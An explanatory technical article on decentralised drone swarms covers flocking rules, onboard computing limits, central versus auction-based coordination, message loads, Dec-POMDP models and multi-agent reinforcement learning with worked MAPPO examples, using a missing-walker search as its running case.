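# Decentralised Drone Swarms: Learned Coordination, Pathfinding, Target Recognition and Human Oversight

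## What a drone swarm is and what its software does

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that adjust their behaviour to one another to carry out a shared task. The aircraft are usually quadcopters, which have four rotors, and the task might be to look for a missing person, map a damaged building or survey a crop. Software on each drone uses data about nearby drones to adjust that drone's flight.

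Engineers and diplomats have not agreed on a definition of a swarm or on its minimum size. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) offer a working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. They report that some experts accept a swarm of two, while others want at least 40. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a range from three drones to thousands. It also lists preprogrammed flight paths among the ways to control a swarm. This is hard to reconcile with the view of the experts in the UN study, who agreed that members of a swarm have to collaborate and not merely fly in large numbers.

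When one drone in a fleet of individually piloted drones drifts off course, the others don't adjust until a pilot notices and steers them, because all the coordination happens between people. Software now lets one person direct many aircraft at once, and people often call the result a swarm. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast argues that "single operator, multi-platform" is the better name for most current technology.

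In a light show, too, the other drones carry on, since each one replays a stored path. The news site DroneXL (2026) reported that a Chinese company set a record on 3 February 2026 by flying 22,580 drones over Hefei from a single computer. In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) did not count earlier shows of more than a thousand drones as autonomous swarms. They required each drone to have its own computer, sensors and radio, and to fly without direct commands from a leader, a base station or a person. Publicity can obscure this distinction. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* lists a show of 33,615 drones in Sichuan on 20 May 2026 as an example of "distributed control", a phrase that does not specify whether the drones responded to one another. As Ekelhof and Persi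 Paoli point out, an observer who cannot inspect the algorithms will often be unable to tell, and the number of drones does not show it either.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose four quadcopters have to search a rough field for a missing walker. Each runs the same cycle many times a second: it senses its own state, exchanges states with its neighbours, computes an action and carries it out. A swarm adds the exchange to a robot's ordinary cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

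A drone's state is mainly its position, velocity and orientation. No single sensor measures all of these, so software combines readings from several into one estimate. A gyroscope measures rotation, an accelerometer measures acceleration, a magnetometer gives the heading, a pressure sensor gives the height, and a GPS receiver gives the position. The search drones also carry cameras. A recognition program finds objects in the camera images and assigns them to classes, so the sensing step outputs a short statement such as "possible person, at this spot" instead of a picture.

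Each drone also has a radio, which broadcasts a brief message and picks up the messages of any drone within range. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2014) describes an early flock in which each drone broadcast its identity, position, velocity, attitude and status ten times a second, over a range of about 50 to 100 metres. *SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent platform, built for research at the Swiss university EPFL, in which each drone broadcasts the path it plans to fly, so that a neighbour can check where the drone is about to be as well as where it is. In the field search, the drones would also share which strips of ground they have covered.

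In the third step, the software decides where the drone should go and how to get there. A policy, meaning a rule that turns observations into actions, might send drone 3 to the unsearched corner. A trajectory planner then does the pathfinding by computing a route for the next few moments that goes around the tree and stays clear of drone 2, and it keeps revising that route. The planner in Toumieh and colleagues' swarm looked 1.2 seconds ahead, in twelve steps of a tenth of a second, and had 100 milliseconds to produce each new plan. Some learned policies output a speed or a turn directly, without a separate planner. This software usually runs on a companion computer, a small general-purpose machine carried alongside the drone's flight electronics.

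Those electronics are the flight controller, a board that reads the motion sensors and adjusts the speed of each motor to keep the aircraft stable and produce the thrust and rotation requested. It has no information about walkers or search strips. The drone moves, its sensors give new readings and the cycle starts again.

The steps run at different rates, and there are delays between them. In the 2014 flock, the GPS receiver gave five readings a second while steering commands went out 40 times a second, so eight commands in a row could rely on the same position reading. A position took roughly 0.4 seconds to get from one drone's receiver to another drone's computer, with occasional gaps of whole seconds. When a drone's target velocity changed, its motion took about another 1.5 seconds to follow. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Sensing, Communication and Control enabled Agile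 UAV Swarm*, argue that designing sensing, communication and control separately reduces performance, and propose designing them as one closed loop. The field search shows why they might be right, because if messages arrive late, the drones have to fly farther apart to be safe, and their cameras may then miss parts of the ground.

### Written rules and learned policies

The best-known answer to what each member of a group should compute came from film animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to show a flock of birds on screen without scripting every bird's path, which was tedious, prone to error and hard to edit afterwards. Reynolds gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in descending order of priority:

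1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their velocity, meaning both speed and heading.
3. Stay close to them.

No boid leads, and each responds only to what is near it. The second rule also supports the first, because two boids with the same velocity stay the same distance apart and are unlikely to collide soon.

The 2014 drones flew on a version of these rules. If a neighbour came closer than a set distance *r*₀, a drone accelerated directly away from it with a strength of

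*D* × min(*r*₁, *r*₀ − *d*)

where *d* is the distance between the two, *D* sets how stiff the response is, and *r*₁ caps it so that a very close neighbour does not provoke a violent swerve. A second term pulled the velocities of nearby drones together. In place of Reynolds's third rule, the team kept the flock together with a virtual wall around the flying area.

Rules like these keep a group together and intact, but they don't cover searching a field. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) concede in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* that their simple rules limit how far a swarm can pursue complex goals. An engineer can write further rules by hand or have a computer learn them.

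The computer usually learns a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The network that estimates distance in Toumieh and colleagues' swarm has 26.5 million parameters. It takes a pair of images from two viewpoints and estimates a distance for every pixel, with an average error of about 10 centimetres at 2 metres. The mapping software enlarges every obstacle to allow for this error. A network for spotting people learns in a similar way, from images that humans have labelled.

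A search policy is harder to train this way, because nobody can supply the correct move at every moment of a search. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The policy acts, normally in a simulator, and a program scores the results with a number called the reward. The reward rises a little for each newly viewed patch of ground and a lot for finding the walker, and it falls when a drone passes too near another. Over many attempts, training changes the policy's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, even if the reward came only later.

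The policy must also cope with partial observability, meaning that no drone has data on the whole situation. Drone 1 has no view behind the hedge. If drone 4 flies out of radio range, its last message goes out of date, and drone 1 cannot determine whether the strip drone 4 was heading for has been searched. A good policy has to pick a move that works tolerably in either case, and a record of earlier observations helps it do so. Researchers model such a team as a Dec-POMDP, which a later section defines.

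Learned behaviour is harder to inspect than a written rule. Anyone can find the distance at which a drone starts to turn away by reading the repulsion rule above, but not by reading a network's millions of parameters. In *Computing on the Fly*, the report of a workshop of 47 experts on civil drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn that a network may respect a constraint throughout training but violate it in a new situation.

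### Weight, power, memory and bandwidth

A quadcopter uses power just to stay in the air, and every gram of computer or battery increases the power it needs. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the smallest research drones, which weigh 27 to 33 grams, draw 7 to 10 watts in total. Their motors take about 95% of that, leaving at most 200 to 300 milliwatts for all sensing and computing. The graphics processors that larger drones use for vision draw more than 10 watts, more than an entire nano-drone.

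Memory is just as scarce at that size. A nano-drone has a few megabytes, according to *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026). The distance-estimating network described above would need about 26 megabytes even at one byte per parameter.

Heavier drones can carry more computing power, but it is still limited. Toumieh and colleagues' drones weigh 660 grams and carry a graphics processor. With the distance network running, the software used 95% of the processor, nearly all of it for that network, and produced about seven sets of distance maps a second. At the planner's speed limit of 10 metres a second, a drone would travel about 1.4 metres between sets. A larger network might estimate distances better, but it would run more slowly, and the team concluded that it would not improve navigation.

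A drone can send its images to a powerful computer on the ground instead of processing them on board. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* lists the drawbacks for nano-drones. The delay keeps the drone within a few tens of metres of its base station, noise on the channel corrupts data, outsiders can eavesdrop on the link or block it, and the radio may use more power than the onboard computing it replaces.

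Bandwidth, the amount of data the radio can carry in a given time, limits the whole group. If every drone receives every other drone's broadcast, a round of messages among *n* drones means *n*(*n* − 1) receptions, which is 12 for the four search drones and 9,900 for a hundred. Reynolds found that the computing time for simulated flocks grew in the same way. He noted that real birds seem to avoid this, perhaps because each is aware of only its two or three nearest neighbours. Drone engineers have borrowed the idea. Verdoucq and colleagues had each drone react to just two others, and Toumieh and colleagues put each drone on its own network and let only essential data cross between them. Limited bandwidth is also why a search drone would do better to send "possible person, at this spot" than a video stream.

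### From simulated birds to outdoor swarms

Reynolds's boids were simulated and did not have to cope with wind or dropped radio messages, and it took 27 years for a comparable flock of multicopters to fly outdoors. Before then, one team flew ten fixed-wing aircraft together in 2011, but at different fixed heights, so they hardly needed to avoid one another. Other teams flew quadcopters indoors, directed by a central computer. Tollast, in the RUSI commentary, says weak onboard processors held swarms back until the chip company Nvidia released a compact module in 2015. That seems right for drones that navigate by camera. Flocking by GPS needs much less computing, and Vásárhelyi and colleagues managed it in 2014 with a miniature computer on each of ten quadcopters. Each aircraft weighed about a kilogram and could fly for up to 20 minutes.

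Their main problem was delay. Drones that respond late to one another overshoot, correct and overshoot again, and the disturbance spreads through the flock like a traffic jam that forms on a motorway for no apparent reason. The term that brings neighbours' velocities closer together was there largely to damp these oscillations.

By 2018 the same group had 30 drones flying outdoors among obstacles. It had rewritten the velocity rule to account for braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. Close neighbours therefore had to match velocities almost exactly, while distant ones could differ. Vásárhelyi and colleagues tuned the new rules' many interacting settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidate settings and varies them. Each run simulated 15,000 ten-minute flights and took two to six days on a supercomputer. The best settings still allowed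 occasional collisions in simulation because the algorithm also rewarded a dense flock, so the researchers widened the spacing by hand before flying real drones.

Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, raised the number of drones to 100, in self-organised traffic inside a circle with a radius of 125 metres. Some later experiments had aims other than size. In April 2025 Verdoucq and colleagues flew ten drones near Bordeaux and varied how strongly each aligned with its two chosen neighbours. With weak alignment the drones formed a loose cluster, and with strong alignment they moved as a school in one direction. The group was most sensitive to a disturbance, such as an intruding drone, in a range between the two. In the outdoor flights this range was at alignment settings about twice as high as in simulation, which the researchers attribute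 mostly to their simplified model of how the drone moves.

These drones did not meet the strict standard of 2018. Each had its own control program, but the commands reached the aircraft through a drone-show company's ground station, and position reports came only once a second. Toumieh and colleagues flew six drones for about two hours in total without a collision. The drones planned their paths onboard, but they flew in an indoor arena 8 metres square, where external cameras measured their positions and a host computer sent them the measurements. Toumieh and colleagues therefore call only the planning algorithm "decentralized".

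## Central control, onboard coordination and the designs in between

Drone swarm designs range from a single computer that directs every drone to a flock with no leader. In *Commanding the Swarm*, the defence analyst Scharre (2015) arranged them into four models, from most to least centralised. We can compare them using the earlier search for the missing walker, now with six drones and a map that divides the field into twelve strips.

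Under central control, every drone reports its position and battery level to one planner. The planner works out the whole search and sends each drone its two strips. It may run on a ground computer or on one of the drones.

Under hierarchical control, two of the drones act as squad leaders. Each leader receives half the field, or six strips, and divides the strips among itself and two other drones.

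In coordination by consensus, the drones exchange messages about which strips each could reach most easily, then divide the strips by a vote or an auction, without a central planner.

In emergent coordination, each drone keeps its distance from its nearest neighbours and keeps moving onto ground it has not yet covered, so the six spread out over the field without anyone allocating strips. Reynolds's simulated birds flocked this way. The drones may not need radios, since animals in a herd coordinate by watching one another.

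### Computing, coordination and approval

Calling a swarm "decentralised" often conflates where the computing happens, who coordinates, and what a person must approve. When a planner on a lead drone directs the swarm, all the computing happens onboard, but control is still central. Verdoucq and colleagues tested nearly the reverse arrangement, in which drones followed decentralised rules but received their commands through a ground station.

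The US Naval Postgraduate School combined central and onboard control in another way when it flew 50 small planes together in August 2015. Robohub's *Fifty planes in the air running ROS & Gazebo* (2015) reports that each plane carried its own computer, shared its position and status with the others, and received commands. The US Navy reported that the planes flew in two groups of 25 and performed basic leader-follower behaviour, and that operators guided them through an interface built for swarms.

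Human approval can be added to any of these designs, but central control does not guarantee it, because the central planner may be a program that acts without approval. Suppose the six search drones have divided the field by auction and one camera picks up a possible person. The software could make that drone hover at its current height and send a picture to a ranger, who must agree before it takes a closer look. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a similar arrangement in Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a US military research programme. Software on the vehicles proposed actions, and a human supervisor could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. Scharre suggests dividing the human work too, so that one person sets goals and another approves high-risk actions such as the use of force.

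### One round of an auction

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced two auction methods that many later ones build on. In the simpler method each drone holds one task at a time. Its bid is a number that the software computes, and in this example the shortest distance wins. Three drones are bidding for three strips, at these distances:

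| | Strip 1 | Strip 2 | Strip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 60 m | 160 m | 220 m |
| Drone B | 160 m | 160 m | 50 m |
| Drone C | 40 m | 60 m | 200 m |

A ridge blocks the radio between A and C, but B can reach both.

1. Each drone claims the nearest strip for which its table holds no better bid. A and C both claim strip 1, at 60 and 40 metres, and B claims strip 3 at 50.
2. The drones broadcast their claims. B receives both claims to strip 1 and keeps C's, because 40 beats 60. Nothing from C has reached A, so A's table still lists A as the winner.
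3. B passes on C's winning bid. A's software gives up strip 1 and tries again. It cannot beat B's 50 metres for strip 3, so it claims strip 2 at 160 metres.
4. A broadcasts the new claim and B relays it to C. C already holds a strip and makes no further bid. The three tables now match, and the auction is over.

The drones fly 250 metres in total to reach their strips. A central planner with the same table would have sent A to strip 1 and C to strip 2, which would have cut the total to 170 metres and the longest flight from 160 metres to 60. The auction does not produce this plan because C's software picks the best strip for C without considering which strip that leaves for A.

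In Choi and colleagues' other method, each drone bids for an ordered bundle of tasks, so the bids also take into account the route from one strip to the next. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) cites a proof that the resulting allocation scores at least half as much as the best possible one. The proof applies when the drones maximise a total score, so it does not limit the extra distance in the example.

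Drones can also coordinate without bidding by first agreeing on the data. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which each member runs its own copy of a central planner. Once all the copies have the same data, they produce the same plan, and each member carries out its part. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) points out that there is no upper limit on how long agreeing on the data can take, and that agreement is impossible while the network is split in two.

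Auctions tolerate differences in the drones' data better, but they still need a chain of radio links to carry the bids. *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) gives an example in which two agents out of contact choose the same task, each assuming it will earn the full reward. Without B to relay C's bid, A and C would both have flown to strip 1.

### When messages get lost

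*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) used simulations to test how lost messages affect six allocation methods. Four robots had to visit ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. In one test, the robots had to agree on a complete plan before moving. A bundle auction produced a stable plan in 98 of 100 trials with perfect communication, but in only 9 of 100 when half the messages were lost.

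Two other methods, in which each robot plans for its teammates as well as itself, succeeded in all 100 trials even at that rate of loss. The test suited them because every robot started with the full list of targets and starting positions, and one of the methods sent no allocation messages that could be lost. The result is good evidence for putting a copy of the planner on every drone when the task is known in advance, but weaker evidence for doing so in a search where the drones gather information as they go.

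Lost messages did less harm once the robots were moving and could reallocate targets as they went. Under the method that best limited the longest journey, that journey averaged 21.9 steps with perfect communication and 24.4 with 40% of messages lost, an increase of about 11%. Some of the harm was duplicated work, because a robot that missed a teammate's report of reaching a target might go there too. Across the degraded conditions, when the methods were set to reduce total travel, this happened 1.15 times per mission with one method and 3.4 times with another. The simulator never dropped the messages that prevent collisions, so these figures measure efficiency, not safety.

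### The message load

Suppose that 50 drones, as many as flew in 2015, each send ten updates a second, the rate of Vásárhelyi and colleagues' first outdoor flock. A central station receives 500 updates a second and sends back 500 instructions, so it handles 1,000 messages. If every drone shares its updates with all the others, each of the 500 updates arrives at 49 drones, which makes 24,500 receptions a second. If each drone shares with only six neighbours, there are 3,000. The totals for larger swarms are:

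| Drones | Central station, messages in and out | All-to-all, receptions | Six neighbours, receptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 24,500 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 99,000 | 6,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 2,495,000 | 30,000 |

Central control requires the fewest messages in total, but they all pass through the central station. If each drone exchanges messages with six neighbours, it receives 60 a second whether the swarm has 50 members or 500. If every drone shares with every other, each receives 490 a second in a swarm of 50 and 4,990 in a swarm of 500.

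Sharing with neighbours saves radio capacity only if the signals are too weak to reach the rest of the swarm. If all 50 drones are within range on one channel, their 500 broadcasts take up the same airtime however many drones use them, so sharing with neighbours saves only processing. Messages also take longer to cross the swarm when they pass from neighbour to neighbour. A warning that passes through seven drones, and waits up to a tenth of a second at each, can take 0.7 seconds.

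Designers can also have drones send fewer messages. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* describes a version of the bundle auction in which drones broadcast only when certain events occur. It needed 52% less communication and allocated tasks equally well. In Lott and Honary's degraded conditions, the simple one-task auction used 5.2 messages for every step the team moved, compared with 2.1 for the method that used the fewest.

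### What each design gains and gives up

A central controller is a single point of failure, because strips are no longer allocated if it stops. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a remedy in which a fixed rule picks another drone to take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. This only works if that drone carries the necessary hardware and software. In a hierarchy, the loss of a leader leaves only one squad without direction. A swarm that coordinates by consensus or emergent behaviour loses only the failed drone's share of the work, although a faulty drone that keeps transmitting can still mislead its neighbours.

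The designs also differ in where delays occur. A drone that must wait for instructions reacts late to a gust or an obstacle, so even centrally controlled drones usually avoid obstacles by themselves. Drones in a decentralised swarm react quickly to local events but may need many rounds of messages before they all agree. Scharre accepts that such a swarm might have a somewhat worse overall plan in exchange for faster reactions.

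Central control is generally the easiest to predict, because an order passes through one controller and then to each drone. Emergent coordination is the hardest, because the group's behaviour doesn't follow obviously from the rule each drone obeys. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, whose comparison rests on expert interviews and their own analysis, describe one decentralised design that is fairly predictable. Each drone carries a library of programmed behaviours, and the operator selects one for the swarm to run, but the library may contain nothing suitable for an unexpected situation.

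Central control is also easier to audit. If a strip went unsearched, an investigator can check the central planner's log for the data it had and the plan it sent. After an auction, the investigator has to collect every drone's log, align the timestamps and work out which bids each drone had received at the time. In the example above, A and C both claimed strip 1 at first, and the investigator would need the message arrival times to establish that C's better bid had not yet reached A. With emergent coordination, there may be no explicit allocation to record.

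### Testing the trade-off

*Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues, 2024) tested the usual claims for centralised and decentralised control in simulation. Small ground robots had to visit every part of an arena four metres square. In the three more centralised designs, one or more drones directed the robots from overhead. In the two decentralised designs, the robots moved at random, and one of these designs also used drones as beacons to send robots away from crowded spots.

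With eight ground robots, the more centralised designs covered at least 99.9% of the arena on average, while the decentralised designs covered about 92% and took roughly twice as long. When four of the eight robots broke down partway through, the decentralised designs ended with about 80% coverage and the more centralised ones with about 60%, but the decentralised robots had been running for up to three times as long. Compared at the same moment, the more centralised designs did as well or better.

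This is strong evidence against assuming that decentralised control copes better with every kind of failure, but it does not settle the matter. Jamshidpey and colleagues never disabled the supervising drones, which is the failure decentralisation is supposed to guard against. The decentralised robots also wandered at random, which makes them a weak comparison, whereas an auction like the one above would have given them a plan. The centralised designs were handicapped too, because they could not change their routes after a breakdown.

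A swarm can also combine designs. Scharre proposes that a swarm could plan centrally while bandwidth is plentiful and let the drones decide for themselves when it is not. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *Self-organised Communication-aware Control Structures for Robot Swarms*, Kelly (2025) tested a hybrid in which the amount of central control changed during the mission.

Kelly simulated 25 agents in an area 100 metres square. Events appeared at random, mostly near the middle, and the agents had to find each one and observe it for a set time. The agents first wandered independently. When the number of events within an agent's sensing range reached a threshold, that agent stopped and became a team leader. Others joined when they came within radio range of the leader or an existing member. Once a minute the leader moved its least useful outlying member to a better spot,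 and members that had seen no events for a while left the team.

The threshold set the degree of centralisation. At one event, teams formed almost everywhere, and Kelly called this setting "highly centralised". The hybrid waited for three events, and in a fully decentralised version no teams formed at all. These were the median results:

| Design | Wait before an agent observed an event | Messages to the operator per second |
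|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 42.1 s | 10.0 |
| Highly centralised | 34.0 s | 4.6 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 s | 3.7 |

The hybrid's wait was 37% shorter than the decentralised swarm's and 22% shorter than the highly centralised one's. Kelly's explanation is that agents with a low threshold commit too early and form teams in poor places, which take time to correct. The hybrid's advantage over the decentralised swarm shrank to 26% with 100 agents and 14% with 500. The operator received fewer messages because each leader combined its team's reports into one, but the teams exchanged more messages among themselves. The abstract of an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (Kelly, Soorati and colleagues, 2024), gives the hybrid's lead over the centralised system as 19.2%, but in that paper's results 19.2% is the centralised system's lead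 over the decentralised one.

More centralisation therefore does not guarantee better performance, at least on this task. But the highly centralised setting still had separate local teams, and Kelly acknowledges that the study had no benchmark with a single leader who could view the whole area. The study also tested only one task, in simulation, with agents that could pass through one another. Jamshidpey and colleagues' result may differ because their arena stayed the same throughout, so a fixed route could cover all of it, whereas Kelly's events appeared in unpredictable places. Searching mapped strips for a walker who stays put is more like Jamshidpey and colleagues' task.

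The best threshold for a hybrid depends on the designer's aim. Kelly tried 252 combinations of the threshold and the time that idle members stayed in a team. Waits were shortest with a threshold of four events and an idle time of 20 seconds. The operator received the fewest messages with a threshold of seven and an idle time of 270 seconds. Kelly then had the agents adjust both settings during the mission by copying whichever values had scored best so far. The median wait was 32.1 seconds, shorter than the decentralised swarm's but longer than the hybrid's with its threshold fixed at three. Agents with low thresholds became leaders first and earned high scores early, so their settings spread through the swarm before it had tried many others.

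## How a group of drones learns a shared policy

A neural network has far more parameters to tune than the two settings in Kelly's agents. In *Dashing for the Golden Snitch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained drones to race through waypoints without hitting one another. Their policy network is small, but it still has about 21,000 parameters for three drones. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) sets such parameters by training several agents together.

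### The search as a Dec-POMDP

A Dec-POMDP, or decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, models a team whose members share one reward but each observe only part of the situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. Suppose that three drones search a field divided into a hundred square cells. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, lists the parts of the model, which for this search would be:

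| Part | Meaning | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The members of the team | Three drones |
| States, *S* | Every way things could really be | Positions of the drones and the walker, and which cells the drones have covered |
| Actions, *Aᵢ* | What agent *i* can do | Move one cell north, south, east or west |
| Transition function, *T* | Probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | A gust sometimes carries a drone into the wrong cell |
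| Reward, *R* | The team's score for a state and a set of actions | One point for each newly covered cell |
| Observations, *Oᵢ* | What agent *i* can receive | Its own cell, its camera's report and any messages |
| Observation function, *O* | Probability of each observation, given the actions and the resulting state | The camera sometimes misses the walker or reports a bush as a person |
| Horizon, *H* | Number of steps | Moves until the batteries run low |
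| Discount, *γ* | How much less a later reward counts | At 0.99, a point earned 100 moves from now counts as 0.37 |

A solution is a set of policies, one for each drone, that maximises the expected value of *R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …. Each policy maps a drone's history, which is everything it has observed and done, to its next move. Amato warns that a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the full history. For example, the latest image may not show a doubtful shape that the drone's camera picked up ten moves ago. Many policy networks therefore carry a summary of the history from one step to the next.

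### Why nobody computes the best policy

Even a toy version has too many policies to try one by one. In this version, each drone makes five moves, choosing from four options each time, and its camera reports only "shape" or "nothing" between moves. A drone has no reports before its first move, one of two possible reports before its second, and one of 16 possible sequences of reports before its fifth. Over all five moves there are 31 such cases, and a policy needs a move for each, so each drone has 4³¹ possible policies, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Three drones have about 10⁵⁶ combinations of policies. If they make ten moves instead of five, the number of combinations has 1,848 digits.

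*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, proves a limit on how fast any method can be, even one that avoids trying every set of policies. The paper considers whether any set of policies reaches a given expected reward within a horizon shorter than the number of states. For one controller that observes everything, a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem. For two or more agents with separate observations, the question is among the hardest in a class called NEXP, and no method can answer every case in polynomial time. If NEXP is larger than the class of problems that computers can solve in exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

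The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent receives the location of one square on a huge board and must name the tile that belongs there, without knowing which square the other received. They can avoid a negative expected reward only if they work out in advance a complete tiling that follows the puzzle's rules about neighbouring tiles, and both answer from it. Drones out of radio contact similarly need a joint plan that covers everything each of them might observe.

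Bernstein and colleagues also showed that the problem is just as hard when the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. In that case, the difficulty arises because each agent must act on only its own observations, and it would disappear if the agents could share every observation instantly. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular search may be much easier. But it explains why researchers settle for policies that training can no longer improve through small changes, even though these may fall well short of the best.

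### Learning alongside other learners

Training several drones at once adds two difficulties. The first, called non-stationarity, is that each drone's environment changes as the others learn. Suppose drone 1 learns to search the east half of the field because drone 2 keeps to the west. If drone 2 then learns to search the east as well, the moves that used to earn drone 1 points now earn few, and the data from earlier flights are misleading even though the field hasn't changed. Menor de Oñate and van Kampen (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Planetary Exploration*, warn that policies that adapt too quickly to one another are likely to oscillate.

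The other difficulty is credit assignment, because a team reward doesn't show how much each drone contributed. For example, a team of three drones earns one point for each distinct cell it covers. Drones A and B both fly to cell 1, and drone C flies to cell 2. The team scores 2 and each drone receives a reward of 2, although either A or B added nothing.

We can find each drone's credit by removing it and scoring the team again. Without A, B still covers cell 1 and the team still scores 2, so A's credit is 0. B's credit is 0 for the same reason. Without C, the team scores 1, so C's credit is 1. The credits add up to 1 instead of 2 because cell 1 stays covered if either A or B is missing, but not if both are.

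A credit of 0 tells the training program that B was redundant, but not whether B had a better move. A method called COMA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018) compares the move that a drone made with the moves it might have made, while holding the other drones' moves fixed:

advantage = *Q*(actual moves) − average of *Q* over the drone's possible moves

Here *Q* is the total reward expected after a set of moves, and the average weights each possible move by its probability under the drone's policy. Suppose B's policy was equally likely to choose cell 1 or the empty cell 3. The team would have scored 2 with B in cell 1 or 3 with B in cell 3, an average of 2.5, so B's advantage for choosing cell 1 is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Training makes B less likely to choose cell 1 and more likely to choose cell 3.

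However, if A's policy was the same as B's, A's advantage is also −0.5, and both policies shift towards cell 3, where the drones may then meet instead. Assigning credit well at one moment does not remove non-stationarity, because the calculation holds the other drones' behaviour fixed when that behaviour is about to change.

Amato reports that COMA has been influential but that newer methods tend to outperform it. Some of these learn a separate value for each drone's moves and combine the values into an estimate for the team. QMIX, for example, requires that raising one drone's value never lowers the team estimate. If each drone then chooses its own highest-valued move, the combination also has the highest estimated value for the team.

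### Centralised training, decentralised execution

During training, a simulator can supply information that no drone will have in flight, such as the walker's true position. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this information to improve the policies, but each drone then runs its policy on local information alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for cooperative teams. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the term, and applies it to any method that trains with information the agents will later lack.

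Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, studied a widely used version, multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). It has two networks. The actor is the policy and receives what one drone observes. The critic can also receive information about the whole team, and it estimates how much reward is still to come. Training repeats this cycle:

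1. The drones fly many simulated searches with the current actor, while the program stores their observations, moves and rewards along with information about the whole field.
2. The program works out each move's advantage, meaning how much better things went than the critic had estimated.
3. It changes the actor's parameters to make moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.
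4. It changes the critic's parameters to bring the estimates closer to the rewards that followed.
5. It discards the data and starts again with the new actor.

Menor de Oñate and van Kampen's version collected batches of 4,800 time steps and updated the networks five times on each. Most of their runs lasted around 100,000 simulated missions or more. After training, only the actor goes onto the drones.

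Complete information about the state can mislead the critic if it doesn't also receive what the drones have observed. For example, a second look at a doubtful shape gives the drones more information but doesn't change the walker's position. A critic that receives only the walker's true position therefore gives the look no value, and training discourages it. Amato recommends giving the critic both the state and the drones' histories. Yu and colleagues' experiments also favoured a mixture of global and local information. Joining all the agents' observations into one input worked badly, especially with many agents.

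### One MAPPO update

Suppose the critic estimated 4 more points before drone 1 moved north. The move earned 1 point, and the critic then estimated 5 more from the new situation. Ignoring the discount, the advantage is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2. Training should make the move north more likely, but a large change based on one lucky flight could ruin the policy.

MAPPO limits the change by comparing the new actor with the actor that collected the data. The ratio *r* is the new probability of the move divided by the old one. For each move, training tries to raise

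min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

where *A* is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With *ε* = 0.2 the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If the old probability of moving north was 0.20, the objective changes like this:

| New probability | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
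| 0.22 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.24 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Raising the probability from 0.20 to 0.24 raises the objective from 2.0 to 2.4, but clipping keeps the objective at 2.4 if the probability rises further. Clipping doesn't limit the probability itself, so updates based on other moves can still push it past 0.24. The critic's estimate for the earlier situation moves from 4 towards 6.

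Taking the minimum matters when a move's probability has changed in the wrong direction. Suppose the advantage is −2, but updates based on other moves have raised the probability to 0.30. The unclipped value is −3.0 and the clipped value is −2.4. The minimum keeps the full penalty of −3.0, so lowering the probability still improves the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method for single agents, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

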